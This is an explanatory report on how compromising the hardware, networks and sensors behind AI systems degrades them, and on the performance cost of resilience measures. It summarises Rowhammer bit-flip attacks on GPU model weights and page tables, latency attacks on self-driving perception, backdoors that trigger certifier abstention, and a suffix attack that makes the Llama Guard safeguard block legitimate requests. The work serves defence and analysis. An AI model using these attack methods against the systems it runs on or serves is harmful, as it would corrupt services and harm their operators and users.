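# When the Computers Behind an AI System Are Hacked: Loss of the AI Function and the Performance Cost of Resilience

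## How hacking removes or degrades an AI function, and why protection costs performance

A machine-learning function turns data into predictions or decisions, using patterns learned from examples. It runs on ordinary equipment. Sensors or databases supply the data, networks carry it, processors and memory handle the computation, and a screen, a motor or another program receives the result. Someone who breaks into that equipment can stop the function, slow it down or change its results without knowing much about machine learning. A platform compromise occurs when an attacker controls or interferes with the hardware, software, network or sensors the function runs on.

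Much of the technology that machine-learning developers rely on is general-purpose, such as cloud servers and developer accounts. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, expects attackers to compromise these systems first and then use them to reach the training data or the model. Herpig also repeats the information-security maxim "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder will get in at some point and preparing to recover.

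Engineers can prepare for a hack by adding spare components, checking memory for errors, restarting computers at intervals, keeping a simpler controller in reserve, cutting the machine off from outside networks, or having it stop when something looks wrong. These are resilience measures, which limit the harm of a compromise or restore the function afterwards. Most of them take away some speed, accuracy or service, and many do so even when nobody is attacking. Whether a measure is worth having depends on how bad an unprotected failure would be and how often attacks happen, and nobody knows that frequency with much confidence.

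### From the camera to the brakes

In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a camera sends pictures over the car's data network to a computer. The computer's processor runs a neural network, whose learned parameters, or weights, are stored in memory. The neural network estimates where the people are, and a brake controller uses that estimate to apply the brakes. An intruder anywhere along this path can block, delay or corrupt the braking command.

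An attacker who controls the camera's internal software can switch it off, withhold its pictures, or send an old recording of an empty street. If the car receives the recording, it can hit someone even though every later component works correctly. On the network, a flood of junk messages can crowd out or delay the pictures, and forged messages can replace them. Where cars share what they see by radio, forged messages can also come from outside the vehicle. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down, lists injected vehicle-to-vehicle messages among the attack routes that researchers have demonstrated.

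An intruder with sufficient rights on the computer can end the detector's program, start other programs that use up its processor time, or edit the code so that it discards some of what it finds. A subtler attack changes the model's weights in memory, where a few flipped bits can have a large effect. In one fault-injection experiment that Gu and colleagues review, 31 flipped bits raised an object detector's processing time by up to 71.6 milliseconds, a factor of 20.4. Other flips crash the program or change its answers. Error-correcting memory repairs some flips but adds overhead. An attacker with write access can also delete the model file or replace it with one that runs too slowly or has a blind spot.

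The brake controller acts on the neural network's output, so a compromised controller can make that output useless even when it is correct. It can ignore a command, apply it late or apply it at the wrong strength.

Which remedies can work depends on where the attacker broke in. A second neural network doesn't help if it runs on the same compromised computer as the first. A simple radar-based braking rule still works if the camera is hacked, but not if the brake controller is. A fallback (the simpler controller, conventional automation or human procedure that takes over from the AI) protects the system only to the extent that it doesn't depend on parts the attacker controls.

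Security engineers divide the damage into loss of availability and loss of integrity. A function loses availability if it fails to deliver its output when someone or something needs it, as when a camera goes dead. It loses integrity if someone improperly alters its data, software or outputs, for example by forging a picture. A late output counts as a loss of availability, since a braking command that arrives after the last moment for braking is about as useless as no command. Delay is easy to miss. Gu and colleagues, who take the division between availability and integrity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that a slowed model may still give exactly the right predictions, so a check on accuracy alone may not detect the delay.

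### Attacks that go through the model's data

Most research on machine learning security concerns attacks through a model's inputs or training data, rather than hacks of the computers it runs on. The best-known type uses an adversarial example, an input designed to deceive the model. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains it with an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and most of the huskies did not, so the classifier came to rely on snow. Someone who discovers this can add a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky and make the classifier label it a wolf. In data poisoning, an attacker slips manipulated items into the training data so that the finished model has a fault. Some of these faults, called backdoors, stay dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

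In both cases, the computers can run the right program on the right weights and still produce a wrong result, because the learned pattern was exploitable or corrupt. An engineer can often recover from a platform compromise by wiping the machine and reinstalling clean software, but a poisoned model may need retraining and redeployment, which Herpig considers harder than an ordinary software patch.

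Platform compromises and attacks on the model overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. An attacker can break into a server to poison training data, for example, and both kinds of attack can cause the same harm. Gu and colleagues separate what increases a detector's computation from how the attacker triggers it, because a crafted picture, a poisoned training set and a flipped bit can all overload the same stage. A platform compromise differs in the access it requires and gives, so hardening the model against deceptive inputs does little against someone who can switch off the camera.

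### Stopping, limping and carrying on

How a system behaves after a failure depends partly on its design. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state, often a stop. A fail-operational system keeps performing its task, at least for a time. A system in degraded mode keeps working with reduced function, like a car engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

Engineers have used terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compared the definitions used in the car industry, found that they partly contradicted one another, and offered stricter ones. Under the proposed definitions, a system with a fault is fail-operational if it is in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk) and still provides its specified function at the performance expected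 of a healthy system. It is fail-degraded if it is safe and provides the function, but below that performance. It is fail-safe if it is safe only because it has given up the function, and fail-unsafe if it is not safe.

In one example, a steering system with no mechanical link to the driver uses two electric motors to push the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying force, which is a safe failure for that motor on its own. Whether the car can still steer depends on motor B. The steering is fail-operational if B alone can supply the full range of force the car requires, and fail-degraded if B can supply only part of that range but enough to drive safely. Fail-operational steering requires a larger motor than the car needs when both motors work, and the car carries that larger motor on every trip.

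Stolte and colleagues apply labels such as fail-operational and fail-unsafe to particular combinations of faults, not to a whole system. Car engineers often assume that faults occur one at a time, which is reasonable for worn bearings. But an intruder may disable both steering motors at once, so a steering system that is fail-operational under the usual analysis can be fail-unsafe against a hacker.

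Stopping is not always safe either. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it reaches a stable state, usually a standstill, called the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues observe that this condition lowers the risk, but not necessarily to an acceptable level. Cardenas (2024) describes a related problem with automatic recovery in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a submission to the US government. Present methods steer a machine towards areas that its designers chose in advance as safe, and they fail if the chosen area is unsafe at the time. Cardenas still wants recovery to be automatic, because a human investigation can take hours or days, and a chemical reactor with rising internal pressure may explode before an analyst understands the problem.

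### Four ways to pay

If the fallback is to take over automatically, a monitor has to decide when. The monitor can be wrong, and someone can deceive it, so resilience has drawbacks beyond the price of the backup equipment.

The standing cost is the performance lost whenever a protective measure is enabled. Checking every memory access or running every computation twice takes capacity that the AI function could otherwise use. In safety engineering, designers decide how much of this burden to accept based on how serious a failure would be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual scale of safety integrity levels, from 1 (such as traffic lights) to 4 (an aircraft's electronic flight controls), with each higher level typically bringing more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on operation.

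The fallback cost is the performance lost while the fallback is in control. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, sort fallbacks by what they give up. Some, such as a simpler model or a hand-written rule, keep answering but give worse answers. Others maintain answer quality by refusing to act or by spending more time and money, as when a person reviews the case. Human review takes seconds, roughly a thousand times longer than the milliseconds a model needs.

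Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off in a system that runs a small model on a device and sends difficult inputs to a larger model in the cloud. The attack makes devices send far too many inputs to the cloud, and a defence called Bounded Escalation limits how many requests the cloud accepts. With an overall limit in force during a flood of requests from false identities, the slowest 1% of legitimate requests took at least 85 milliseconds instead of about 1.7 seconds. But the share of legitimate requests from unauthenticated devices that the cloud rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. Because the small model had to handle those requests, modelled accuracy on harmless inputs fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

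A false trip is a switch to the fallback when nothing was wrong. A less sensitive monitor causes fewer false trips but misses more attacks. One way to ease this tradeoff is to tolerate small compromises. *RobResilience* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, takes no action as long as no critical device is compromised and the total degradation stays below a threshold, even if an attack is in progress. This avoids many needless interruptions, but it depends on a correct list of critical devices. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) does not estimate the performance lost to false alarms, because it omits detector errors from its model and leaves the balance between sensitivity, false alarms and continued operation to later work.

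Even a justified switch can do harm. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts physical damage from a defensive response separately from damage from the attack, and penalizes switching back and forth or returning to normal operation too soon.

An induced trip is a switch to the fallback that an attacker causes on purpose. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with certifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no small change to a given input could have altered the model's answer. If the proof fails, the model abstains and the fallback takes over. The researchers trained models with a backdoor that didn't affect answers on ordinary inputs but made the proofs fail whenever a small pattern appeared in the picture. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of provable answers by up to 95 percentage points. They ran these experiments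 on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, so the results show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it would happen on the road. In the scenario they sketch, a car would hand control back to the driver every time it encountered a sign with a sticker bearing the pattern.

Language-model services have the same weakness. Many of them run a safeguard, a second model that blocks harmful requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who has compromised the software on a user's computer and adds a short text to everything the user sends. An attacker with full knowledge of the safeguard Llama Guard 3 could make it block over 97% of legitimate requests without touching the server. An intruder who can rewrite files on the user's machine could also shut the program down, but triggering the safeguard is stealthier because the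 user sees only refused requests.

### When a measure pays

We can turn these performance losses into a decision rule by comparing averages. Lorenz and colleagues calculate the average usefulness of a system with a fallback by weighting the usefulness of the model and the fallback by how often each is in control. The rule below adds the standing performance loss and separates false trips from attacks.

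Let P be normal performance, c the standing cost, f the share of normal time lost to false trips, and B the performance of the fallback. Let a be the share of time under attack, P_a the performance under attack without the measure, and B_a the performance under attack with it. B_a has to include whatever goes wrong before the monitor reacts. Without the measure, average performance is

(1 − a)P + aP_a

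and with it

(1 − a)[(1 − f)(P − c) + fB] + aB_a.

The measure pays if the second expression is larger, which comes down to

a(B_a − P_a) > (1 − a)[(1 − f)c + f(P − B)].

The left side is the performance loss the measure prevents during attacks, and the right side is the loss it causes the rest of the time, through its constant overhead and by tripping when there is no attack.

As an invented example, suppose the AI function scores 100 in normal operation and a protective measure lowers that by 5 points whenever the function is running. False trips switch the system to a fallback for 1% of normal time, and the fallback scores 40 whether or not there is an attack. The average loss outside attacks is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 60, or 5.55 points. If an unprotected failure means no service, scored at 0, the measure raises the score by 40 points during attacks and breaks even when the system is under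 attack about 12% of the time. If an unprotected failure means a disaster scored at −10,000, break-even falls to about 0.055%.

| Score of an unprotected failure | Break-even share of time under attack | The same share of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 44 days |
| −100 | 3.8% | 14 days |
| −1,000 | 0.53% | 46 hours |
| −10,000 | 0.055% | 5 hours |

Almost everything depends on the number in the left-hand column, which is a judgement about how bad a disaster is. Engineers do not make that judgement alone. The National Academies define safety risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, and stress that the tolerable level varies with the setting, so it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military use. A protective measure that is essential for an airline may not be worthwhile for an air force flying the same aircraft.

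In this example, false trips reduce performance more than the standing cost does once they take up about 7.7% of normal time. At 10%, they raise the first row's break-even from 12% to 21%. Whatever the attack rate, the measure helps only if B_a exceeds P_a. A fallback that depends on the hacked brake controller does no better than the AI did, so the measure only reduces performance.

The same arithmetic applies to Hoffman's hypothetical choice between two self-driving cars. One crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions but is easy to deceive. The other resists deception but crashes once in a hundred thousand miles, which means nine more crashes per million miles. Even if no attack on the second car ever succeeds, it is the better choice only where attacks on the first would cause more than nine crashes per million miles. A developer who thinks an attack unlikely might therefore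 reasonably choose the first car. Hoffman's example concerns deceptive inputs, but the same reasoning applies to hacked computers.

### The attacker sets the rate

The weak point of the rule is a, because past frequency is a less reliable guide to attacks than to failures caused by worn-out parts or stray radiation. Attackers choose when to act, so a decade without attacks may only mean that nobody had a reason yet. They can also choose a more dangerous moment, such as on a motorway at night rather than in an empty car park, so P_a and B_a during real attacks may be much worse than tests at random times suggest.

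Induced trips cause a deeper problem. Suppose an attacker can deceive the monitor but cannot harm the AI function itself. Without the measure, the attack has no effect and P_a is 100. With the measure, performance drops to 40. The saving B_a − P_a is therefore −60, and more attacks make the measure look worse. In the first row of the table, one hour of induced trips cancels the benefit of an hour and a half of real attacks. In the last row, about 167 hours of induced trips are needed to cancel the benefit of one hour of real attack. Designers of dangerous machinery can therefore accept a monitor that is fairly easy to set off, but designers of a chat service perhaps should not.

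The measure can also change the attack rate. A visible defence may deter attackers, but it may also give them more targets. *Graph Analytics for Cyber-Physical System Resilience Quantification* (2025), which compares designs for a water-treatment system, warns that a more resilient architecture may expose more critical points. If the attack rate changes, the two systems need different values of a. For example, if an unprotected failure scores 0 and both systems are under attack 10% of the time, the unprotected system averages 90 and the protected one 89. If protection halves the time under attack, the protected system averages 91.7. If attackers can easily trip the monitor and this doubles the time under attack, it averages 83.6.

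Assuming the worst, that a is 1, is not a good basis for choosing either, because it justifies any measure with B_a above P_a, however much performance is lost when there is no attack. A designer who reasoned like that would never leave the fallback. It seems more useful to calculate the break-even share first, and then ask whether anyone has the means and the motive to reach it. For a delivery robot, an attacker would have to keep it out of action for 44 days a year, which is a lot of work for little reward. For a chemical plant, the break-even share is five hours a year, which a single successful break-in could reach.

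## Corrupted GPU memory and the cost of error correction

While a neural network runs, its weights are stored in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most machine-learning computation. Access controls normally stop one program from writing to another program's part of that memory. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker gets around these controls by repeatedly reading their own data, which causes an electrical disturbance that changes bits in another program's data.

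GPU memory is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. This normally does no harm, because the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so. But if a program activates the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can leak enough charge to change its bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

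Researchers described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. Manufacturers responded with a defence called target row refresh, in which the memory chip keeps a short list of the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get past it by also activating many decoy rows, which fill the list and displace the rows causing the damage.

### Why one bit can ruin a network

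Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the significant digits. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

Most weights in a trained network are small, and the top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, so an attacker has many targets. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If one weight is 655 and the others are around 0.01, that one product dominates the sum, and the distortion carries into every later layer. Flipping the last significant digit changes the weight by at most a tenth of a percent, which hardly matters.

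*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, which is separate from the computer's main processor and has its own memory. The card was NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 GB of memory that cloud companies also rent out. The attack assumes that error correction is off and that the attacker has only ordinary user rights. It also assumes that the attacker and victim take turns using the card, typically for a quarter of a second each, while both users' data stay in memory.

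The researchers searched four banks (a bank is a section of a memory chip) for 30 hours each and found only eight bits that they could flip. Those eight were enough because the researchers could choose what data was stored there. Many machine-learning programs use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so the researchers could place the victim's weights on a weak bit.

The attack targeted five well-known image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), which sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Before the attack, their first choice was right 71.26% of the time on average. After a single flip in the top exponent bit of one weight, it was right 0.08% of the time, about as often as a random guess. Two other flips, in the significant digits, lowered the average by at most 0.02 percentage points.

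The 0.08% is the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, each with a different weight stored over the weak bit. Eight attempts were enough to bring the average loss above 99% of the original accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour per model. Models with 32-bit weights lost less accuracy because none of the eight bit flips found fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find one that does.

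A classifier with a corrupted weight still answers every request at normal speed, so an operator who only checks that the service responds will miss this loss of integrity. The bad weight stays in memory until someone reloads the model, so half an hour of hammering can spoil days of output.

### The price of error correction

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. When a program reads the data, the memory controller recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has changed, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the controller restores it. If two bits have changed, the controller can detect the error but can't locate it. Three changed bits can produce the same pattern as a single error in a different bit, in which case the controller flips that unchanged bit and treats the data as corrected.

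All eight flips on the A6000 were single-bit flips, so error correction would have repaired them. The card offers it, but it was off by default because it reduces usable memory and speed. The A6000 stores the check bits in a reserved region of its main memory, which takes up about 6.5% of the capacity, or roughly 3 GB of the 48 GB. The controller also has to transfer the check bits along with the data. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3–10% on machine-learning tasks. For someone whose model barely fits on the card, losing 3 GB may matter more than the slowdown.

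Error correction slows the GPU all the time, so the decision rule from the first section applies. If a corrupted model is worth nothing and error correction fully protects it, a slowdown of 3–10% is worth accepting when the model would otherwise be corrupted for at least the same share of the time, or 11 to 37 days a year. A single bit flip could corrupt the model for that long if nobody noticed it for a month. An owner who runs only trusted programs on a private card has less reason to accept the slowdown, although error correction also repairs the occasional flip that happens naturally.

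In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to switch on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). The advice remained sound for the next three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. These targeted page tables, the records that tell the GPU where each program's data lie in memory. Flipping a bit in a page table can redirect an entry to the wrong place, which an attacker can use to read and write any data on the card. From there the attacker can take over the host computer, as heise online's *GPUBreach* explains. According to CyberInsider, GPUBreach could lower a model's accuracy without changing its weights, by altering the instructions of an NVIDIA mathematics library. It could also leak the weights of a large language model.

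Error correction was enough to stop all three attacks because they flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell within the same protected block.

### GPUThor

In August 2026, a University of Toronto team that included all three GPUHammer researchers published *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that error correction does not stop. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. The new attack concentrates on the damaging rows and activates them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The number of flips rose by a much larger factor, because many cells that had survived the weaker disturbance now failed.

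| Attack | Card | Flips per GB, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

For comparison, the strongest attacks on ordinary computer memory have reached about 550,000 flips per GB.

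With so many flips, some land close together. NVIDIA does not publish the details of its error correction, but the researchers worked out that these cards protect data in blocks of 16 bytes. In four banks on each of the four cards, they counted 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The researchers made this count with error correction off, but it could not have repaired these blocks if it had been on.

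The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that left error correction off and gave customers no way to turn it on, so those customers couldn't follow NVIDIA's 2025 advice. On the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it corrected to a wrong value without raising an alarm.

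Error correction therefore turned almost all of the damage it couldn't repair into crashes. After an uncorrectable error, the A6000 stops every program running on it and stays unusable until someone resets it. Most users would prefer a crash to a classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can now shut down the whole card, and stop every other user's work, by flipping two bits almost anywhere in a block that a program will read. This is an induced trip, much like the stops that attackers can trigger in driverless cars (covered in a later section).

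### How much uptime an attacker can take away

The share of time that a card stays in service depends on how long the attacker takes to crash it and how long the operator takes to restore it:

uptime = time to crash / (time to crash + recovery time)

The A6000 crashed about once per hour of hammering. Lin and colleagues estimate that recovery takes "up to 20 minutes", rounded up from an average of 0.3 hours to restart a whole server in a study of GPU servers. An hour of work followed by 20 minutes of recovery leaves an uptime of 60/80, or 75%. Using unrounded numbers, the paper reports a 22.7% loss of availability, or about five and a half hours a day. For the A5000, the researchers estimate one crash every 20 minutes, based on its higher rate of double flips. With 20 minutes of recovery, uptime would be 50%, though nobody has tested this card with error correction on.

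Both percentages illustrate the upper end of the damage, because they assume that the attacker hammers without a break and gets back onto the card as soon as it restarts. An attacker who had half the time on a time-shared card would need about two hours to cause a crash, and uptime would be 86%. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) gives this rate of one reset every two hours for the A6000, although the paper puts it at about one an hour. Uptime depends just as much on the recovery time. If an operator could reset the card in two minutes without restarting the server, uptime would be 97% even with hourly crashes.

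The attacker would also be easy to spot. In the tests with error correction off, the A6000 had more than a thousand flips for every block that had two flips. If the proportion is similar with error correction on, the card would usually correct hundreds of single errors before the first crash, and it keeps a count of them. An operator who checks that count every few minutes could remove the attacker early, or at least refuse to let the same customer back after the first crash. However, Lin and colleagues found that the card largely stops counting after a few thousand errors, and they leave a full study of this kind of monitoring to later work.

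Uptime understates the harm because a crash also destroys unsaved work. Suppose a training job saves its progress every 30 minutes. It loses about 15 minutes of work in each crash, so hourly crashes with 20 minutes of recovery reduce useful time from 75% to about 56%. A service that answers short, separate requests loses very little beyond the downtime. The 3–10% slowdown further reduces output in both cases.

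Repeated crashes can also use up the card's spare memory. After each uncorrectable error, the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. After the ninth such error in one bank, the card sets a flag that makes it eligible for replacement as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours of hammering, so a hostile customer could deprive the owner of a working card. The researchers also point out that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free replacements.

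Error correction did not prevent a takeover of the host computer either. The A6000 keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and during that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. The researchers gained full administrator rights this way after about four days of preparation, but only on a host with its IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The single silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. The Next Web reports takeovers with error correction on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

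### Cards that did not show flips

The four vulnerable cards are all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020 and 2021, and all use GDDR6 graphics memory. GPUHammer produced no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with stacked memory called HBM. GPUThor, though stronger, produced none on the RTX 3080 laptop GPU, the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090, the A30 or the workstation cards of the later Ada generation.

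This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that these cards are safe. GPUThor tested 1 GB of memory on each of them, using access patterns developed on the vulnerable Ampere cards. A card with a different version of target row refresh might need a different pattern. The A6000 looked nearly immune in 2025, when the best attack produced 16 flips per GB. Neither paper reports tests on the H100 or the Blackwell data-centre GPUs that followed it, so the experiments provide little evidence about the hardware that runs the largest models.

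Nobody has yet flipped even one bit on an A100 in these experiments, although some press reports suggested that GPUThor's takeover could work on it. GPUThor claims only that a triple flip, if one could be produced, could slip through unnoticed, because the A100 uses the same strength of error correction as the A6000. Both teams tested only NVIDIA products. AMD's *GPUHammer*, a bulletin about the 2025 attack, lists AMD cards that use GDDR6 and recommends error correction as protection, the same advice that GPUThor showed to be inadequate for NVIDIA's cards.

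### Other protections and what they cost

NVIDIA issued a new security notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarized it for the organizations that supply its computers. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now together with the IOMMU. OSG warns against treating it as a complete solution. NVIDIA also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, reviewing who shares each GPU, and monitoring for memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

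Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's model or crashing another's work, but it is expensive if customers don't need a whole card. A customer who uses a GPU a quarter of the time would have to rent all of it, which could make each useful hour up to four times as expensive. Error correction, by comparison, slows work by 3–10%. The Next Web notes that many newer cloud companies make their money by selling shared GPU time by the hour. A dedicated card also doesn't protect the host computer from the card's own user. The GPUThor takeover with error correction on assumed that the attacker had the card to themselves. Nor does a dedicated card protect a company that runs a downloaded model or software package on its own machine, since the hostile program may already be on that machine.

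Partitioning separates customers with less overhead. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU that divides the memory so that different customers' data never share a bank. Since Rowhammer works only between nearby rows in the same bank, this blocks the attack on another customer's weights. But partitioning limits flexibility, because a customer with a quarter of the memory cannot load a model that needs a third of it, even when the rest of the card is idle. GPUHammer did not test whether an attacker could get around the partitions.

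Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory chips contain their own error correction, separate from the kind that the A6000 offers. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that it comes on automatically in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. Owners of these cards don't have to choose between speed and protection, but they can still be vulnerable if several flips fall close together. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it. Other customers then keep working and nobody has to reset the card, which removes most of the downtime in the calculation above. Someone who already owns A6000s would have to buy new hardware to get these protections.

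More thorough remedies would have to come from the manufacturers. They could use stronger codes that repair several flips at once, but these need more check bits and bandwidth than the existing scheme, which already slows the card by up to 10%. They could also count how often programs activate each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Designers have developed this method for ordinary computer memory, but Lin and colleagues say that its overhead on GPUs is still unknown.

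An operator can also check the weights directly with a checksum, a short number calculated from a large amount of data that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data does. The operator calculates one when loading the model, recalculates it at intervals, and reloads the weights if the two differ. The GPUHammer paper mentions checksums as a defence but doesn't measure how much they slow the GPU. As a rough estimate, the A6000's memory is rated at 768 GB per second, so reading a 20 GB model once takes at least 26 milliseconds. A check every second would use about 2.6% of the card's memory bandwidth, and a check every ten seconds about 0.3%. Checksums therefore reduce performance less than error correction does, and they don't crash the card.

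However, the model can give wrong answers until the next check, and reloading takes time. If the attacker is still hammering, the fresh copy may soon be corrupted too. A checksum on the weights also misses changes to anything else, such as page tables or the mathematics library that GPUBreach tampered with. Checking and reloading the weights suits a service that can tolerate a few seconds of bad output on a card where error correction isn't available, like the ones the GPUThor team rented.

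## Slowed perception in self-driving cars

A self-driving car repeats the cycle from camera to brakes many times a second. Its perception software works out where other road users are, and if that software slows down, the controller acts on outdated positions. Attacks that cause such delays are called latency attacks, and they are attacks on availability even if every result is correct.

### How far a car travels on old information

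A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) take 0.1 seconds as a normal processing time in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*. The car would travel 1.4 metres in that time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) slowed perception to an average of 2.5 seconds in *SlowPerception*, and the car would travel about 35 metres in that time.

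Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, and it brakes fairly hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Braking takes about 14 metres, so with the normal delay the car stops after about 15 metres. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, it reaches the pedestrian at full speed after 2.2 seconds, before the brakes come on. The car can stop in time only if the delay is below about 1.2 seconds.

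The real delay can be longer than the processing time. If the software finishes processing one picture before it takes the next, a pedestrian who appears just after a picture is taken won't show up until the next one. At 2.5 seconds per picture, the car may take 5 seconds to react, during which it travels 69 metres.

Controllers can compensate for some delay by predicting how other vehicles will move. The one that Chen and colleagues used assumes that other vehicles keep their present speed. This helps with a car already in view, but not with a pedestrian who wasn't in the earlier image. Such controllers commonly predict only about 2 seconds ahead.

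Slowing one component doesn't always make the whole system late. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues give a simple condition for software whose stages run one after another. Let T be the normal total time, D the deadline, and f the share of T that the attacked stage takes up. An attack that makes this stage A times slower causes a missed deadline only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose perception normally takes 50 milliseconds, the attacked stage takes 6% of that time, and the deadline is 100 milliseconds. To make perception miss the deadline, the attacker has to make that stage about 18 times slower. Making it ten times slower raises the total to only 77 milliseconds.

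### Overloaded computers and overworked software

An attacker can delay perception by overloading the car's network or computer, for example with junk messages or extra requests. The delay grows as unprocessed pictures queue up. If 30 pictures arrive each second and the overloaded computer can process only 10, 60 pictures are waiting after three seconds, and the newest has to wait another six seconds.

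The other way to slow perception is to feed the software images that need far more computation than usual. Many detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes that might contain objects. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair, so going from 101 boxes to 19,000 raises the number of comparisons from about 5,000 to 180 million. In one attack that Gu and colleagues review, this increase in boxes raised total processing time only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.

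Later work suggests that attacks on this step are less practical than they first appeared. An independent evaluation of four such attacks, also covered in the survey, found that patterns made for one version of a detector failed on others. Its calculations showed that on a GPU the step could not use up even a 100-millisecond time budget, because the detector limits how many boxes it proposes. Some newer detectors don't use the step.

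The tracker is a better target. It follows each object from picture to picture by comparing new detections with a list of objects already detected. An object stays on the list for a while after it is no longer detected, since a pedestrian may only have walked behind a van. False objects therefore accumulate on the list. A tracker that accepts 300 detections per picture and keeps undetected objects for 30 pictures could accumulate about 9,000 objects.

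An attacker can cause this extra work without hacking anything, for example by projecting a pattern onto a wall. But an intruder can also insert the pattern into the camera's images or send crafted data from another vehicle.

### Tests on real hardware

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested five classes of attack on small research cars. Their figures come from one model, the Yahboom X3, which followed a track at 1–2 metres per second using a single camera and a neural network that chose where to steer. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack in each run. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the car.

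| Attack | Average steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Forged steering commands | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Deceptive pictures, one calculation step | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Deceptive pictures, ten calculation steps | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Noise added to pictures | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic pictures | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
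| Fake lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| Denial of service, delayed pictures | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |
| Denial of service, dropped pictures | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |

Denial of service cut the frame rate by about three quarters but barely changed the steering. The researchers produced the denial of service by adding delays and discarding pictures inside the car's own software, not by flooding a real network. The 1,317% increase in processing time is a poor guide to a typical run because its standard deviation was 1,984 percentage points.

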